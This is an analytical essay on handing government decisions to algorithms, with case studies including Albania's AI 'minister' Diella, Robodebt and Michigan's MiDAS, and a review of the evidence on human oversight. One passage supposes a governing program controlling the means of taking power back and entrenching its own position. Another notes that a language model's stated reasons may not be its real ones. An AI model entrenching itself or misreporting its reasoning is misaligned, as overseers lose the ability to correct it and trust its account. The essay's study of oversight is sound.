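If two-thirds of people prefer tax cuts to hospitals, two-thirds prefer hospitals to defence, and two-thirds prefer defence to tax cuts, then a majority will prefer another option to whatever a program picks. The program needs a rule for choosing among the three, and whoever writes that rule has a large influence on the result. Such cycles seem to be fairly rare in real elections, but even without one, different voting rules can produce different winners from the same votes.

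Much political disagreement is about facts. Nearly everyone wants fewer children to die of preventable diseases, and people who disagree about how to achieve this could use a good forecast. That is a strong reason to delegate forecasting. But people would still have to decide how much an extra $1,500 for a poor family should count against everyone else's gains.

### Results come late, with nothing to compare them to

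Drivers can check a navigation app's forecast against real traffic within the hour. But a constitution might take 40 years to fail, and by then nobody can say how the country would have done under a different one. Even a tax cut is hard to judge, because the economy might have grown anyway.

As with the wrongly stopped benefits, being able to undo a mistake helps little if nobody notices it. If a country could undo 90% of the harm from a bad policy but had only a 5% chance of noticing the harm in time, it would undo 4.5% of the harm on average.

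Governments can sometimes test a policy by applying it to some people and not others. In 2017 and 2018, Finland paid a basic income of €560 a month to 2,000 unemployed people, chosen at random, and compared them with others who stayed on the usual benefits. A government can't run this kind of trial for a decision that affects the whole country at once, such as going to war.

Human politicians get the same poor feedback on their decisions, so the lack of feedback doesn't show that people would govern better than a program. But it does mean that people can't come to trust a program the way they came to trust other machines. Waymo could compare its cars' driving record with that of human drivers. A program that proposes constitutions would have no such record, so neither its supporters nor its critics could prove much about how good it was.

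### The people it binds did not choose it

A driver chooses a navigation app and can ignore it, but a law applies even to people who voted against it, and the police enforce it. Danaher defines legitimacy as the property that coercive public decision-making must have to exercise authority over people rightfully. Good results alone might not make such decision-making legitimate.

John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that a legislature can't transfer the power to make laws to anyone else, because it holds "but a delegated power from the people". On this view, a parliament that let a program write the tax code would be giving away a power that belongs to the people. Locke's reasoning seems to leave open whether the people could hand over the power themselves, for example in a referendum.

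Many philosophers add that a government owes people reasons they can understand and dispute. The EU's founding treaties already require its legal acts to state the reasons behind them. Estlund objects to epistocracy partly because the experts may be unable to give the public such reasons, and Danaher has the same worry about algorithms. He argues that if a program selects people for tax audits, it isn't enough to tell citizens that it finds likely tax evaders. They don't need every technical detail, but they must be able to examine and criticise the factors it uses.

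One reply is that nobody chose their human government either. In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), David Hume mocked the idea of consent by comparing the citizen to a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep, who supposedly accepts the captain's authority by not jumping into the sea. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), gives an account of authority that doesn't depend on consent, and a good enough program could meet its standard. Roughly, someone has authority over you if you would do better, by the reasons that already apply to you, by following their directions than by relying on your own judgement.

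Most people never consented to their government, as Hume says, but they can vote it out, and each voter has one vote, which matters even to those who lose. Raz's account works well for questions such as how much of a medicine is safe, but less well when people disagree about the aim, because they will also disagree about whether the program makes them do better. Raz also accepts that on some matters, deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly.

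### Taking part has a value of its own

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill imagined a despot who sees everything and governs well. He argued that people under such a ruler would become passive, because with no say in their common affairs they would have little reason to think about them. Other writers hold that taking part in government matters even if it improves nobody, because an equal say is part of being treated as an equal.

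Danaher builds this into his main argument. He uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms collect and organise the information behind decisions, and so structure and limit what people can do within it. He doesn't mean that computers have seized power, and he intends the word to be neutral. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Legitimate decision-making must allow people to take part in it and understand it.
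2. Growing reliance on algorithms limits how far they can do either.
3. So reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy.

He thinks results and procedures both count, so a large enough improvement in results could be worth some loss of participation.

The best objection to the argument from participation is that most people take very little part now. About a third of eligible Americans didn't vote in the 2024 presidential election, and a single vote almost never changes the outcome. Officials write most of the detailed rules, and few citizens would want to vote on the standard for drainage pipes. This objection seems right, and it narrows the argument considerably. Participation is a good reason for people to keep the decisions that set aims or decide who belongs, which also express a group's identity, but it is a weak reason for them to keep technical decisions like the choice of pipes.

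### Authority may be hard to get back

The Finnish accountants described earlier struggled to take their work back from a program that only calculated depreciation. To take back tax policy after leaving it to a program for 20 years, a legislature would need people who could still write a budget. It would also need views about the purpose of taxes that hadn't come from the program.

In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) argue that people who rely on AI advice can lose both of these things. The evidence is better for skill than for values. They cite research in which auditors who had mostly worked with decision-support software did worse at audit tasks than colleagues with similar experience. In another study, students wrote better feedback on each other's work with an AI tool, then wrote shorter and more generic comments when the researchers took it away. Buijsman and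 colleagues acknowledge that this second result may not show lost skill, since the students may never have learned to write good feedback alone. Neither study looked at people running a country.

Danaher's example of dependence is an Amazon warehouse. An algorithm puts each item on whatever shelf has space, so a saucepan may sit beside a novel. This wastes less room than sorting by type, and the workers understand its purpose, but they can't find anything without the algorithm. If Amazon switched it off, the company would have to reorganise the whole building before the old method worked again.

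Governments have ways to avoid this. In 1997 Britain's government let the Bank of England set interest rates, but the government still sets the inflation target, and the law allows the Treasury to give the Bank orders in extreme economic circumstances. Parliament could also take the power back with an ordinary law. Some other laws that delegate power expire unless the legislature renews them. With arrangements like these, a legislature can probably take back power it has delegated, as long as it also keeps people who know how to do the job.

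Ways of taking back power from a program don't help if the program controls them. A program that drew the boundaries of electoral districts, or decided which bills reached a vote, could affect whether its opponents ever won a majority. Even without any intention to stay in power, a program told to keep policy stable might favour arrangements that happened to protect its position.

### What better AI would change

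Two common objections to machines in government are that they would govern badly and that nobody could understand the reasons for their decisions. Both could become less serious as AI improves, but some other objections would not.

| Objection | Would better AI remove it? |
|---|---|
| It would govern incompetently | Yes |
| Nobody can understand its decisions | Partly; some of the secrecy is legal, not technical |
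| People disagree about the aim | No, though it could settle some disputes about facts |
| Results come late, with no comparison | Partly; forecasts would improve, but would still be hard to check |
| Nobody gave it authority | No; only people can do that |
| Taking part has its own value | No |
| Authority is hard to recover | No; people may rely more heavily on a better system |

Danaher gives three causes of opacity. Companies and governments keep algorithms secret, programs that learn from data follow rules nobody wrote, and each new program is built on many others. Legislatures could change the secrecy laws, although powerful interests would object. The other two causes are technical, and AI has changed a lot since 2016. For example, a language model can now give fluent reasons for any decision, but those may not be the reasons that produced it.

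Danaher doesn't think having people review the decisions solves the problem. A program may be too complex for anyone to review properly, and if only experts can follow it, ordinary citizens have to trust them, which brings back epistocracy. He also considers giving every citizen a personal AI to explain the government's programs, but fears that people would simply defer to it. His evidence is chess. When he wrote, teams of people and computers were the strongest players, and top-ranked humans made poor partners because they second-guessed the computer too often. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little or nothing, which makes his worry seem more reasonable.

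Still, this standard is too strict. Hardly anyone can follow a whole national budget, and Danaher accepts that people already depend on experts to explain public decisions to them. Competition among these experts protects citizens. An opposition party, a newspaper and a court can each hire somebody to go through the budget and say what is wrong with it. A government that let rival experts examine its software just as freely would meet most of the demand for reasons, even if the average voter never read the code.

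### The case for letting machines govern

Human politicians are biased, often badly informed, and free to make irreversible mistakes. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq, largely because of weapons that inspectors never found. Governments don't have to meet the aviation standard of showing that catastrophic errors will occur less than once in a billion hours. An automated system should be compared with whoever would otherwise do the job, as Garmin's automatic landing system was, and human politicians may not be hard to improve on.

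Machines might also be fairer. Danaher reports an argument by the legal scholar Tal Zarsky that automation protects minorities because it leaves less room for officials' unconscious prejudice. Zarsky also suggests that some people dislike automated profiling because human officials would go easier on people like them. Danaher doesn't endorse the argument, since programmers can build biases into the software. But bias is easier to detect in a program than in a minister, because an auditor can run 10,000 invented cases through the program, changing only the applicant's ethnic group, and count how often the decision changes.

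A fair reply to the argument about consent is that keeping decisions in human hands does not give everyone affected a say. Children, future generations and foreigners have no vote on a government's decisions about debt or war, and may suffer the most from them.

All this is a strong case against assuming that people govern better, but a weaker one for replacing a legislature with one program, because a program's errors are common to every decision it makes. Suppose 101 legislators vote on a question that has a right answer, and each independently has a 55% chance of finding it. The majority will be right about 84% of the time. If 101 copies of one program vote instead, each with the same 55% chance, they will all give the same answer, so the majority will be right only 55% of the time. Real legislators vote with their parties, so they gain much less from voting as a group, and a program that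 was right 90% of the time would do better even than the independent legislators.

The calculation applies only to questions with right answers. A good enough program should probably have a lot of influence on those questions. When the choice is between aims, politicians' bias and ignorance are reasons to want better politicians, or better advice for them, but they don't settle whose aims should win.

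### Governing by formula

Countries already let fixed rules make some political decisions, including who holds power. Every ten years the United States divides the 435 seats in its House of Representatives among the states, using a formula called the method of equal proportions. Each state first gets one seat. The remaining seats then go out one at a time, each to the state with the highest priority number:

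Priority = population ÷ √(n × (n + 1))

Here n is the number of seats the state already has. The formula's result falls as a state gains seats, so other states can receive seats too.

Suppose three states share ten seats. After each state receives its first seat, seven remain. The table shows each state's priority for its next seats, in thousands.

| State | Population | 2nd seat | 3rd seat | 4th seat | 5th seat | 6th seat |
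|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashland | 145,000 | 102.5 | 59.2 | | | |
| Birchland | 305,000 | 215.7 | 124.5 | 88.0 | | |
| Cedarland | 550,000 | 388.9 | 224.5 | 158.8 | 123.0 | 100.4 |

The seven highest numbers are 388.9, 224.5, 215.7, 158.8, 124.5, 123.0 and 102.5. Cedarland therefore ends up with five seats, Birchland with three and Ashland with two. Ashland beats Cedarland to the last seat by 102.5 to 100.4.

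Whether that is fair depends on how people measure fairness. Here, Cedarland has 110,000 people per seat and Ashland has 72,500, a gap of 52%. If Cedarland had taken the last seat, Ashland would have 145,000 people per seat and Cedarland about 91,700, a gap of 58%. The equal proportions method always produces the smaller percentage gap.

But people could just as sensibly compare seats per 100,000 residents. Ashland then has 1.38 and Cedarland 0.91, a difference of 0.47. Giving the last seat to Cedarland would change these to 0.69 and 1.09, a difference of 0.40. Webster's method, which the United States used earlier, minimises this difference, so it would give Cedarland the seat.

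No calculation can settle which kind of gap matters more, so Congress decided by vote. In 1941, members voted largely along party lines to adopt equal proportions, which moved one seat from Michigan to Arkansas, a safely Democratic state. Montana later sued after losing one of its two seats, and in 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that the choice of method was up to Congress.

Since Congress voted in 1941 to divide House seats by a fixed formula, nobody has had to decide which state deserves a seat. New York lost one after the 2020 census because it was 89 residents short, and it had no official to blame or persuade. Leaving the division to Congress can be worse. After the 1920 census, Congress couldn't agree on how to divide the seats, so it left the old division in place for the rest of the decade.

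Many countries set benefits by formula too. In 1972 Congress voted to raise Social Security pensions automatically with prices, starting in 1975. If prices rise by 3%, a pension of $2,000 a month becomes $2,060 without another vote. The original formula mistakenly counted inflation twice for future retirees, once through prices and again through their wages. This would have made their pensions grow far too quickly, so Congress corrected the formula in 1977.

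Small details of such a rule can matter more than most votes. Even a technical-sounding change of price index can be one of the largest spending decisions a government makes. In 2011 Britain switched many benefits and public pensions to a different index, one that usually rises more slowly. If one index rises by 3% a year and the other by 2%, a pension tied to the slower index would be about 18% smaller after 20 years.

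These formulas show that a society can delegate even a decision about who holds power, on certain conditions. The legislature chose the aim and wrote it into the rule, anyone with a calculator can check the result, and an ordinary law can replace the formula. People could not check a program that learned its own method from data in this way, however accurate it was. People also still make the hardest choice, which is what formula to use, as Congress did when it chose equal proportions.

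### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would join his cabinet as minister for public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services. He promised that public tenders would be "100% incorruptible". Diella had started that January as a chatbot on the government's website.

So far there is no public evidence that Diella decides anything as a minister. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) quotes Besmir Semanaj, an IT specialist, calling it "just a chatbot". In a later DW report, he said there was still no public sign of it becoming an autonomous decision-maker. The president's decree didn't list Diella among the ministers, but gave Rama "the responsibilities for the establishment and functioning" of the virtual minister, in AI World's translation.

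Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the relevant parts of two decrees. A majority of the court rejected the request on 8 October 2026. In its statement, which appears in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për 'ministren virtuale' Diella* (2026), the court said that using a technological tool can't create, extend, transfer or replace public powers, a principle close to Locke's. But it dismissed the case because none of the three legal grounds it considered applied. The disputed wording had legal effects only for Rama and set no general rule, the members of parliament weren't a party to any dispute between branches of government, and Diella wasn't a constitutional official whose appointment the court could review.

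The court published its full reasoning a month later. According to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), the court described Diella as an instrument for processing data in procurement, not a minister or a ministry in the legal sense. The rules on who may become a minister therefore don't apply. Two judges dissented and would have struck down the provisions as unconstitutional.

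The ruling sensibly keeps responsibility with a person. It also leaves Albania with a "minister" whose title has no legal meaning, which could easily mislead a company that loses a contract and wants to know who is to blame.

The government's plans are more modest than its announcement. The Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, a government account of a new purchasing system, quotes Rama as saying that work on building the system is only now ready to begin. Diella would gather a company's records from more than 40 public registers, so bidders would no longer have to collect the paperwork. It would also supervise how specifications are written, price ceilings are set and bids are evaluated, but people would still make the decisions. The economy minister hopes to bring AI into procurement by autumn of next year, apparently 2027, according to the agency's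 *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*.

Awarding a contract is better suited to delegation than writing a constitution. The buyer publishes the criteria in advance, losing bidders have a reason to look for errors, and one bad award doesn't bind the whole country for decades. But so much money depends on the award that people have a strong reason to manipulate it, and a program can't fix that if the people around it are corrupt. Someone who wants a particular company to win can write specifications that only that company meets, and a program that applies them correctly will then pick that company.

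Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Tirana Times reports that the agency's director general and her deputy were under house arrest. Nothing suggests that Diella played any part in the tenders, but the agency also oversees the system, so the allegations concern people who could tamper with it.

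Rama points out that only 23% of Albanian contracts attracted a single bid in 2025, compared with 32.3% in the EU. The Albanian figure is respectable, but it wouldn't reveal rigging in which several companies bid and the winner is agreed in advance. The computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia objects to the promise of an incorruptible machine for another reason. "Assuming a machine has no biases implies we must submit to the machine," he says in a report by Channels TV.

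### The Minab school strike

People decided to start the US-Israeli war on Iran in February 2026, and a person formally had the final say over each target, but software helped find the targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled system from Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed about 120 children.

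The cause is disputed. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model, Claude, at the time. In June, The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that month that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. By 26 November the Pentagon hadn't released its findings.

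A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, though reviewers may have had longer for each, because many people can work at once and planners may have chosen some targets long before. But a human's approval adds little if the reviewer sees only the material the machine used. If the intelligence on the school was out of date, a careful officer relying on it could have approved the strike, just as the officers of the *Royal Majesty* kept confirming their position with a broken GPS. To judge how much the human decision mattered, the public would need to know how long the reviewers had, what they looked at, and how often they rejected a target.

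## Automated decisions about individuals in public administration

Every year governments decide millions of individual cases, such as who gets a benefit, who owes tax and who may have a visa. These decisions are easier to delegate than decisions about a constitution or a war. The legislature has already chosen the aim and written the rules, so most of the arguments about legitimacy don't apply. But someone who wrongly loses an income can lose a home as well, and one faulty rule can do this to hundreds of thousands of people.

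### Canada's four levels

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in force since 2019, requires federal departments to grade these systems before using them. It sets four levels, based on how much a system's decisions could affect people. The table uses the directive's 2023 wording.

| Level | Effect | How lasting | Who makes the final decision | Outside review |
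|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Reversible and brief | The system may | None |
| II | Moderate | Likely reversible and short-term | The system may | At least one expert |
| III | High | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | A human | At least one expert |
| IV | Very high | Irreversible and perpetual | A human | At least two experts |

The head of the department must also approve systems at Level III, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve those at Level IV.

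The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. Reversibility and duration still help determine the level, but other factors now count too. The consultation draft, in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), adds the setting in which a system works and the sensitivity of its data to the description of every level. The Secretariat's current guide to the grading, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, lists the same factors. The draft keeps the human final decision at Levels III and IV and requires departments to record every case in which an official overrides the system.

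The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive applies even to a system that only supports an official's decision. A department therefore can't avoid the rules by having someone sign each decision.

### Scoring a benefits program

A system's level comes from a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation (what the department does to reduce the risk), worth up to 77. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points (62 or more) has its risk score reduced by 15%. Officials then divide the risk score by 169. Up to 25% is Level I, 26–50% is Level II, 51–75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV.

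Suppose a department scores a program that stops benefits, like the one in the earlier example. The points in this example are invented, but the maximum scores are real.

| Area | Maximum | Benefits program |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 12 |
| System | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 7 |
| Type of decision | 8 | 4 |
| Impact | 52 | 36 |
| Data | 55 | 23 |
| Total | 169 | 90 |

The program scores 90 out of 169, or 53%, which is Level III. An official must make the final decision to stop a benefit, which matches the earlier grading.

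Now suppose the department has 60 mitigation points. That is 78% of the maximum, so it gets no deduction. Two more points would earn the deduction and lower its risk score from 90 to 76.5, which is 45% of the maximum. The program would then be at Level II and could stop benefits by itself. The questions in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) include whether the department publishes its process for testing data for bias, so a few answers of that kind might be enough to gain the two points. Publishing the process is a good idea, but it doesn't help a claimant who has lost a home. Any system with a risk score between about 86 and 99 could drop to Level II in the same way.

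Adding up the points can also hide one very bad answer. A system with the maximum score for impact and type of decision, and no points anywhere else, would have 60 points, or 36%. That would put it in Level II, even though its effects could be very severe, irreversible and perpetual. Real systems rarely have such lopsided scores, because a program with grave effects usually handles personal data too. Canada could fix the problem by putting any system with irreversible effects in Level III or above, whatever its total.

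Officials who don't know the answer to a question are also instructed to pick the option with the lowest score. This is sensible for mitigation questions, where a low score is the cautious choice, but wrong for risk questions, because a department that knows little about its own system ends up with a lower level.

The questionnaire covers most of the tests for delegation, with questions about reversibility, the severity of the harm, the share of clients affected and the danger of exploitation by fraudsters. It also asks whether the department has a way to manage without the system for an extended period. Departments have to publish the results, so outsiders can dispute them. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* includes an assessment of a tool for managing employment insurance work. The tool scored 30 points on an older version of the questionnaire and was rated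 Level I, so the government did not have to get an outside review or give public notice.

### British and European rules

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises, or the person has explicitly agreed to.

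The word "solely" lets an organization argue that the rule doesn't apply once a person is involved. The EU's Court of Justice limited this argument in 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on the score in their decisions.

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten its rules on automated decisions. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* defines a "significant decision" as one with a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, and counts it as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Organizations may now make most such decisions automatically, as long as they tell the people affected and let them comment, get a human to intervene, and contest the result. The *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) from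 the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, describes this as a move from prohibition to safeguards.

Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. A program that decides on disability benefits will almost certainly use health data, so it needs the claimant's explicit consent or a basis in law that serves a substantial public interest. A program that decides on housing benefit might not use sensitive data, in which case these limits would not apply.

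The Act doesn't define "meaningful". It requires organizations to consider how far a decision relies on profiling, and lets ministers settle further cases by regulation. For the intelligence services it uses a much weaker test, under which a decision is entirely automated only if nobody had an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. A decision is therefore not entirely automated if an officer had that opportunity but never opened the file.

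The EU's AI Act adds a duty to make oversight possible for high-risk systems, which include those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. The people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, override it and stop it, and the organization using it must assign people with the necessary training and authority. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

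| Rule | What it covers | Role of a human | If an official signs each decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | Any technology that makes or supports a federal decision about a client | Makes the final decision at Levels III and IV | Still applies |
| GDPR Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with significant effects | Must usually be available on request when an exception allows automation | Stops applying if the official really decides |
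| UK Act | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Must be available on request | Stops applying if the involvement is meaningful |
| EU AI Act | High-risk AI systems | Must be able to override and stop the system | Usually still applies |

British departments therefore have a reason to call their officials' involvement meaningful, because the four safeguards then no longer apply, although claimants keep any ordinary right of appeal. The ICO cites a survey in which 84% of organizations using AI said they check its output, but only 67% said they check it significantly. The organizations were reporting on themselves, so the true figures may be lower.

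Public bodies already use these systems widely. By November 2025 Britain's public register listed more than 100 algorithmic tools, including ones for detecting welfare fraud and choosing whose taxes to investigate. The welfare department estimates that its tools for detecting fraud in one benefit could save £1.6 billion by 2030–31.

Canada's wide definition also has the advantage of covering very simple systems, which have been some of the most harmful. The AI Act isn't meant to cover programs that only apply rules written by people, so it probably wouldn't cover the formula behind Robodebt, which mainly divided a person's annual income by 26.

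### Robodebt

Australia pays unemployment benefits every fortnight, and the amount depends on what the claimant earned in that fortnight. The tax office usually knows only what someone earned over a longer period, often a year. For many years the benefits agency, Centrelink, compared its earnings records with the tax office's and had officers investigate when they didn't match, often by asking employers for pay records. In 2015 it began testing a cheaper method, which became known as Robodebt and expanded quickly in 2016.

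The new system spread a person's annual income evenly across the year and asked the person to explain any difference. If the person didn't reply, or couldn't find payslips from several years earlier, the system treated the average as the person's real income and calculated a debt.

Suppose Mia earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, or $26,000. She then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting that she earns nothing. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, her income is $1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have earned $1,000 in every fortnight she claimed benefits.

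To see what this does to her benefits, suppose that the full payment is $530 a fortnight. Claimants can earn $100 without losing anything. They then lose 50 cents of each dollar up to $250, and 60 cents of each dollar above that. Australia's main unemployment payment worked roughly like this at the time. On an income of $1,000, the reduction is:

0.5 × $150 + 0.6 × $750 = $525

The system calculates that Mia should have received only $5 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights, this produces a debt of $6,825, although she owes nothing. At first, Centrelink often added a 10% recovery fee, which would bring the total to about $7,500.

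Averaging could also give the wrong result for people who claimed all year. Someone who alternated between earning $2,000 one fortnight and nothing the next was entitled to $530 every four weeks. Averaging reduced this to $10, creating a debt of $520 every four weeks, or $6,760 a year. The method gave the right answer for people with steady earnings, but many people on unemployment benefits have casual or seasonal work. Some of those who received letters had been overpaid, but an average couldn't show which ones or by how much.

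At its peak, the system started about 20,000 cases a week, roughly as many as officers had previously investigated in a year. If an officer needed two hours to collect and check one person's payslips, a week's cases would have required more than 1,100 officers. The scheme was cheap to run because the people accused had to collect and check their payslips themselves.

Staff had a formal role in reviewing the debts. Many passed them without a proper review because managers' targets rewarded volume over accuracy, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), an analysis by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions use personal data. Better targets would have helped, but only if staff had also gone back to collecting evidence. A conscientious officer who rechecked Mia's case using the tax record would have divided $26,000 by 26 and got $1,000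 again.

Appeals didn't stop the scheme either. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging of this kind didn't comply with the law, and from 2017 a tribunal cancelled some people's debts for that reason. Appealing against those rulings would have taken the question to a court, but the government didn't appeal and kept using the same method on everyone else. An appeal can correct one decision, but when every decision has the same fault, somebody also has to stop the system. In November 2019, facing a test case in the Federal Court, the government stopped raising debts from averages alone and conceded that the debt in that case was unlawful.

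### Why repayment did not undo the harm

The court that later approved a settlement found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of almost A$2,000 each. The government agreed to repay this money and cancel the remaining debts.

Robodebt wasn't a reversible mistake, even though money is normally easy to give back, because people had to live with the debts for months or years first. If Mia paid her $7,500 debt with a credit card that charged 20% a year, and could afford only the interest, she would have paid $4,500 in interest by the time the refund arrived three years later. A refund of the debt alone wouldn't cover any of that interest.

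The settlement included A$112 million in compensation, or roughly A$280 for each eligible person. In September 2025, after evidence emerged that officials had known about the legal problem, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. This was for harm that the refunds had not covered, but by then some people had been waiting nearly ten years.

Other effects could not be measured in money. Debt collectors pursued people who owed nothing, and many claimants spent months afraid of an agency they depended on for food and rent. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the agency pursued them for debts. In its 2023 report, the commission called the scheme "crude and cruel".

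In the earlier expected-loss model, the share of harm undone would be close to 100% for the money taken but much lower for the harm as a whole. An official filling in Canada's questionnaire could easily have considered only the money and mistakenly ticked "reversible".

### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan made a similar mistake and imposed even harsher penalties. In October 2013 its unemployment agency began using MiDAS, a system that checked benefit claims for fraud and could rule that a claimant had committed it without a human decision. Like Robodebt, it sometimes spread earnings evenly over a longer period and treated the averages as actual weekly income. It then sent claimants questions, often through an online account they had stopped using. If a claimant didn't answer within ten days, MiDAS recorded the case as fraud.

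The agency demanded the benefits back, plus interest and a penalty of four times the amount. A person wrongly accused of improperly collecting $2,000 in benefits therefore faced a bill of at least $10,000. The state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

The agency stopped letting MiDAS decide alone in 2015 and later reviewed its findings. An early review of 22,427 automatic fraud findings concluded that 93% were wrong. The full review covered more cases:

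| How the agency decided | Fraud findings | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

These percentages are shares of the accusations, not of all the claims MiDAS examined. Even if a fraud detector wrongly accuses only a small fraction of honest people, most of its accusations can be wrong, because nearly everyone is honest. If 1% of 100,000 claimants commit fraud, and the program catches all 1,000 of them but also accuses 5% of the others, then 4,950 of its 5,950 accusations are false, or 83%. Nobody should punish people automatically on the basis of such a program, but it could still help investigators choose which files to open first.

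### Whether human review works

Michigan's figures are some evidence that human involvement reduces errors. The error rate was about half as high when a person was involved, though staff may have handled clearer cases. Human involvement was still a very poor safeguard, because almost 10,000 false accusations were made in cases where a person was involved.

The best-known critique of such safeguards is Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 oversight policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and others require meaningful human involvement. Green found that almost all of them relied on abilities that people probably don't have. In experiments and in practice, people often miss an algorithm's errors and sometimes override it when it is right.

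Green also argues that these policies can make matters worse, because a government can defend a bad algorithm by pointing out that an official has the final say, and then blame the official when the algorithm fails. Green would instead require an agency to show, before it uses an algorithm, that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and that the agency's staff can oversee it. The public would be able to examine this evidence before the agency went ahead.

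Green's survey covered what policies require and didn't measure how many errors each one prevents. The argument that human reviewers can't catch errors rests on other research, including experiments in which participants had little training and nothing at stake. Trained officials with enough time might do better. But Green's proposal to put the burden of proof on agencies seems right, since an agency that believes its reviewers can catch errors should be able to demonstrate it.

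The EDPS analysis describes several cases that support Green. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could change the result, but they were overworked, poorly trained and had no clear guidance on when to disagree. Managers in some offices also discouraged or forbade changes. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil rights group, found that advisers changed fewer than 1 result in 100.

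In 2020, when the pandemic cancelled exams in England, the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise pupils' grades. About 40% of the grades came out lower than teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that it had no power to change how the regulator used the algorithm. (Some reduction was reasonable, since teachers tend to predict generously. The government abandoned the grades within days anyway.)

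A larger experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had 1,400 professionals make hiring and lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce discrimination, some from an AI that wasn't, and some received none. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. They weren't government officials, but officials also have employers whose interests can conflict with fairness, as Robodebt showed when the government wanted to raise more debts.

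A common proposal is to have the system explain its decisions. An explanation may help a claimant challenge a decision, but it may also make a wrong answer more convincing to a reviewer. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients. They chose less accurately when the computer's recommendation was wrong but came with a simple explanation.

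The evidence is strongly against assuming that a reviewer makes a system safe. It shows less about how well review can work under good conditions, because the government cases all involve poor conditions.

### What makes a review real

The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from a 2024 study by Sterz and colleagues. Reviewers need a way to intervene, enough information to judge the decision, the freedom to overrule it, and the intention to protect the people it affects. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026, turns these conditions into items an organization can check. Reviewers also need enough time, and the organization needs records that show whether reviewers are catching errors.

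Reviewers' time limits how many automated decisions an office can check. If an office makes 10,000 decisions a week and has 20 reviewers who each work 35 hours, they have 700 hours in total, or just over four minutes per decision. If a proper review takes 30 minutes, they can handle only 1,400 decisions a week. The office could hire more people, or it could have the 20 reviewers look only at decisions to stop a benefit and let the program approve straightforward claims. The second option makes sense because a wrong approval usually harms the claimant much less than wrongly stopping a benefit, although it may cost the office money.

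The EDPS checklist recommends a maximum workload for each shift without giving a number. That is reasonable, since a disability claim takes longer to review than a change of address. But an office could set the maximum at 500 cases a day and still follow the recommendation.

The information has to include something the program didn't produce. For Robodebt that meant payslips, and for a fraud accusation it might mean a phone call to the claimant. The checklist recommends displaying the program's confidence in each result. This could direct attention to doubtful cases, but only if the confidence is lower for results that are more likely to be wrong.

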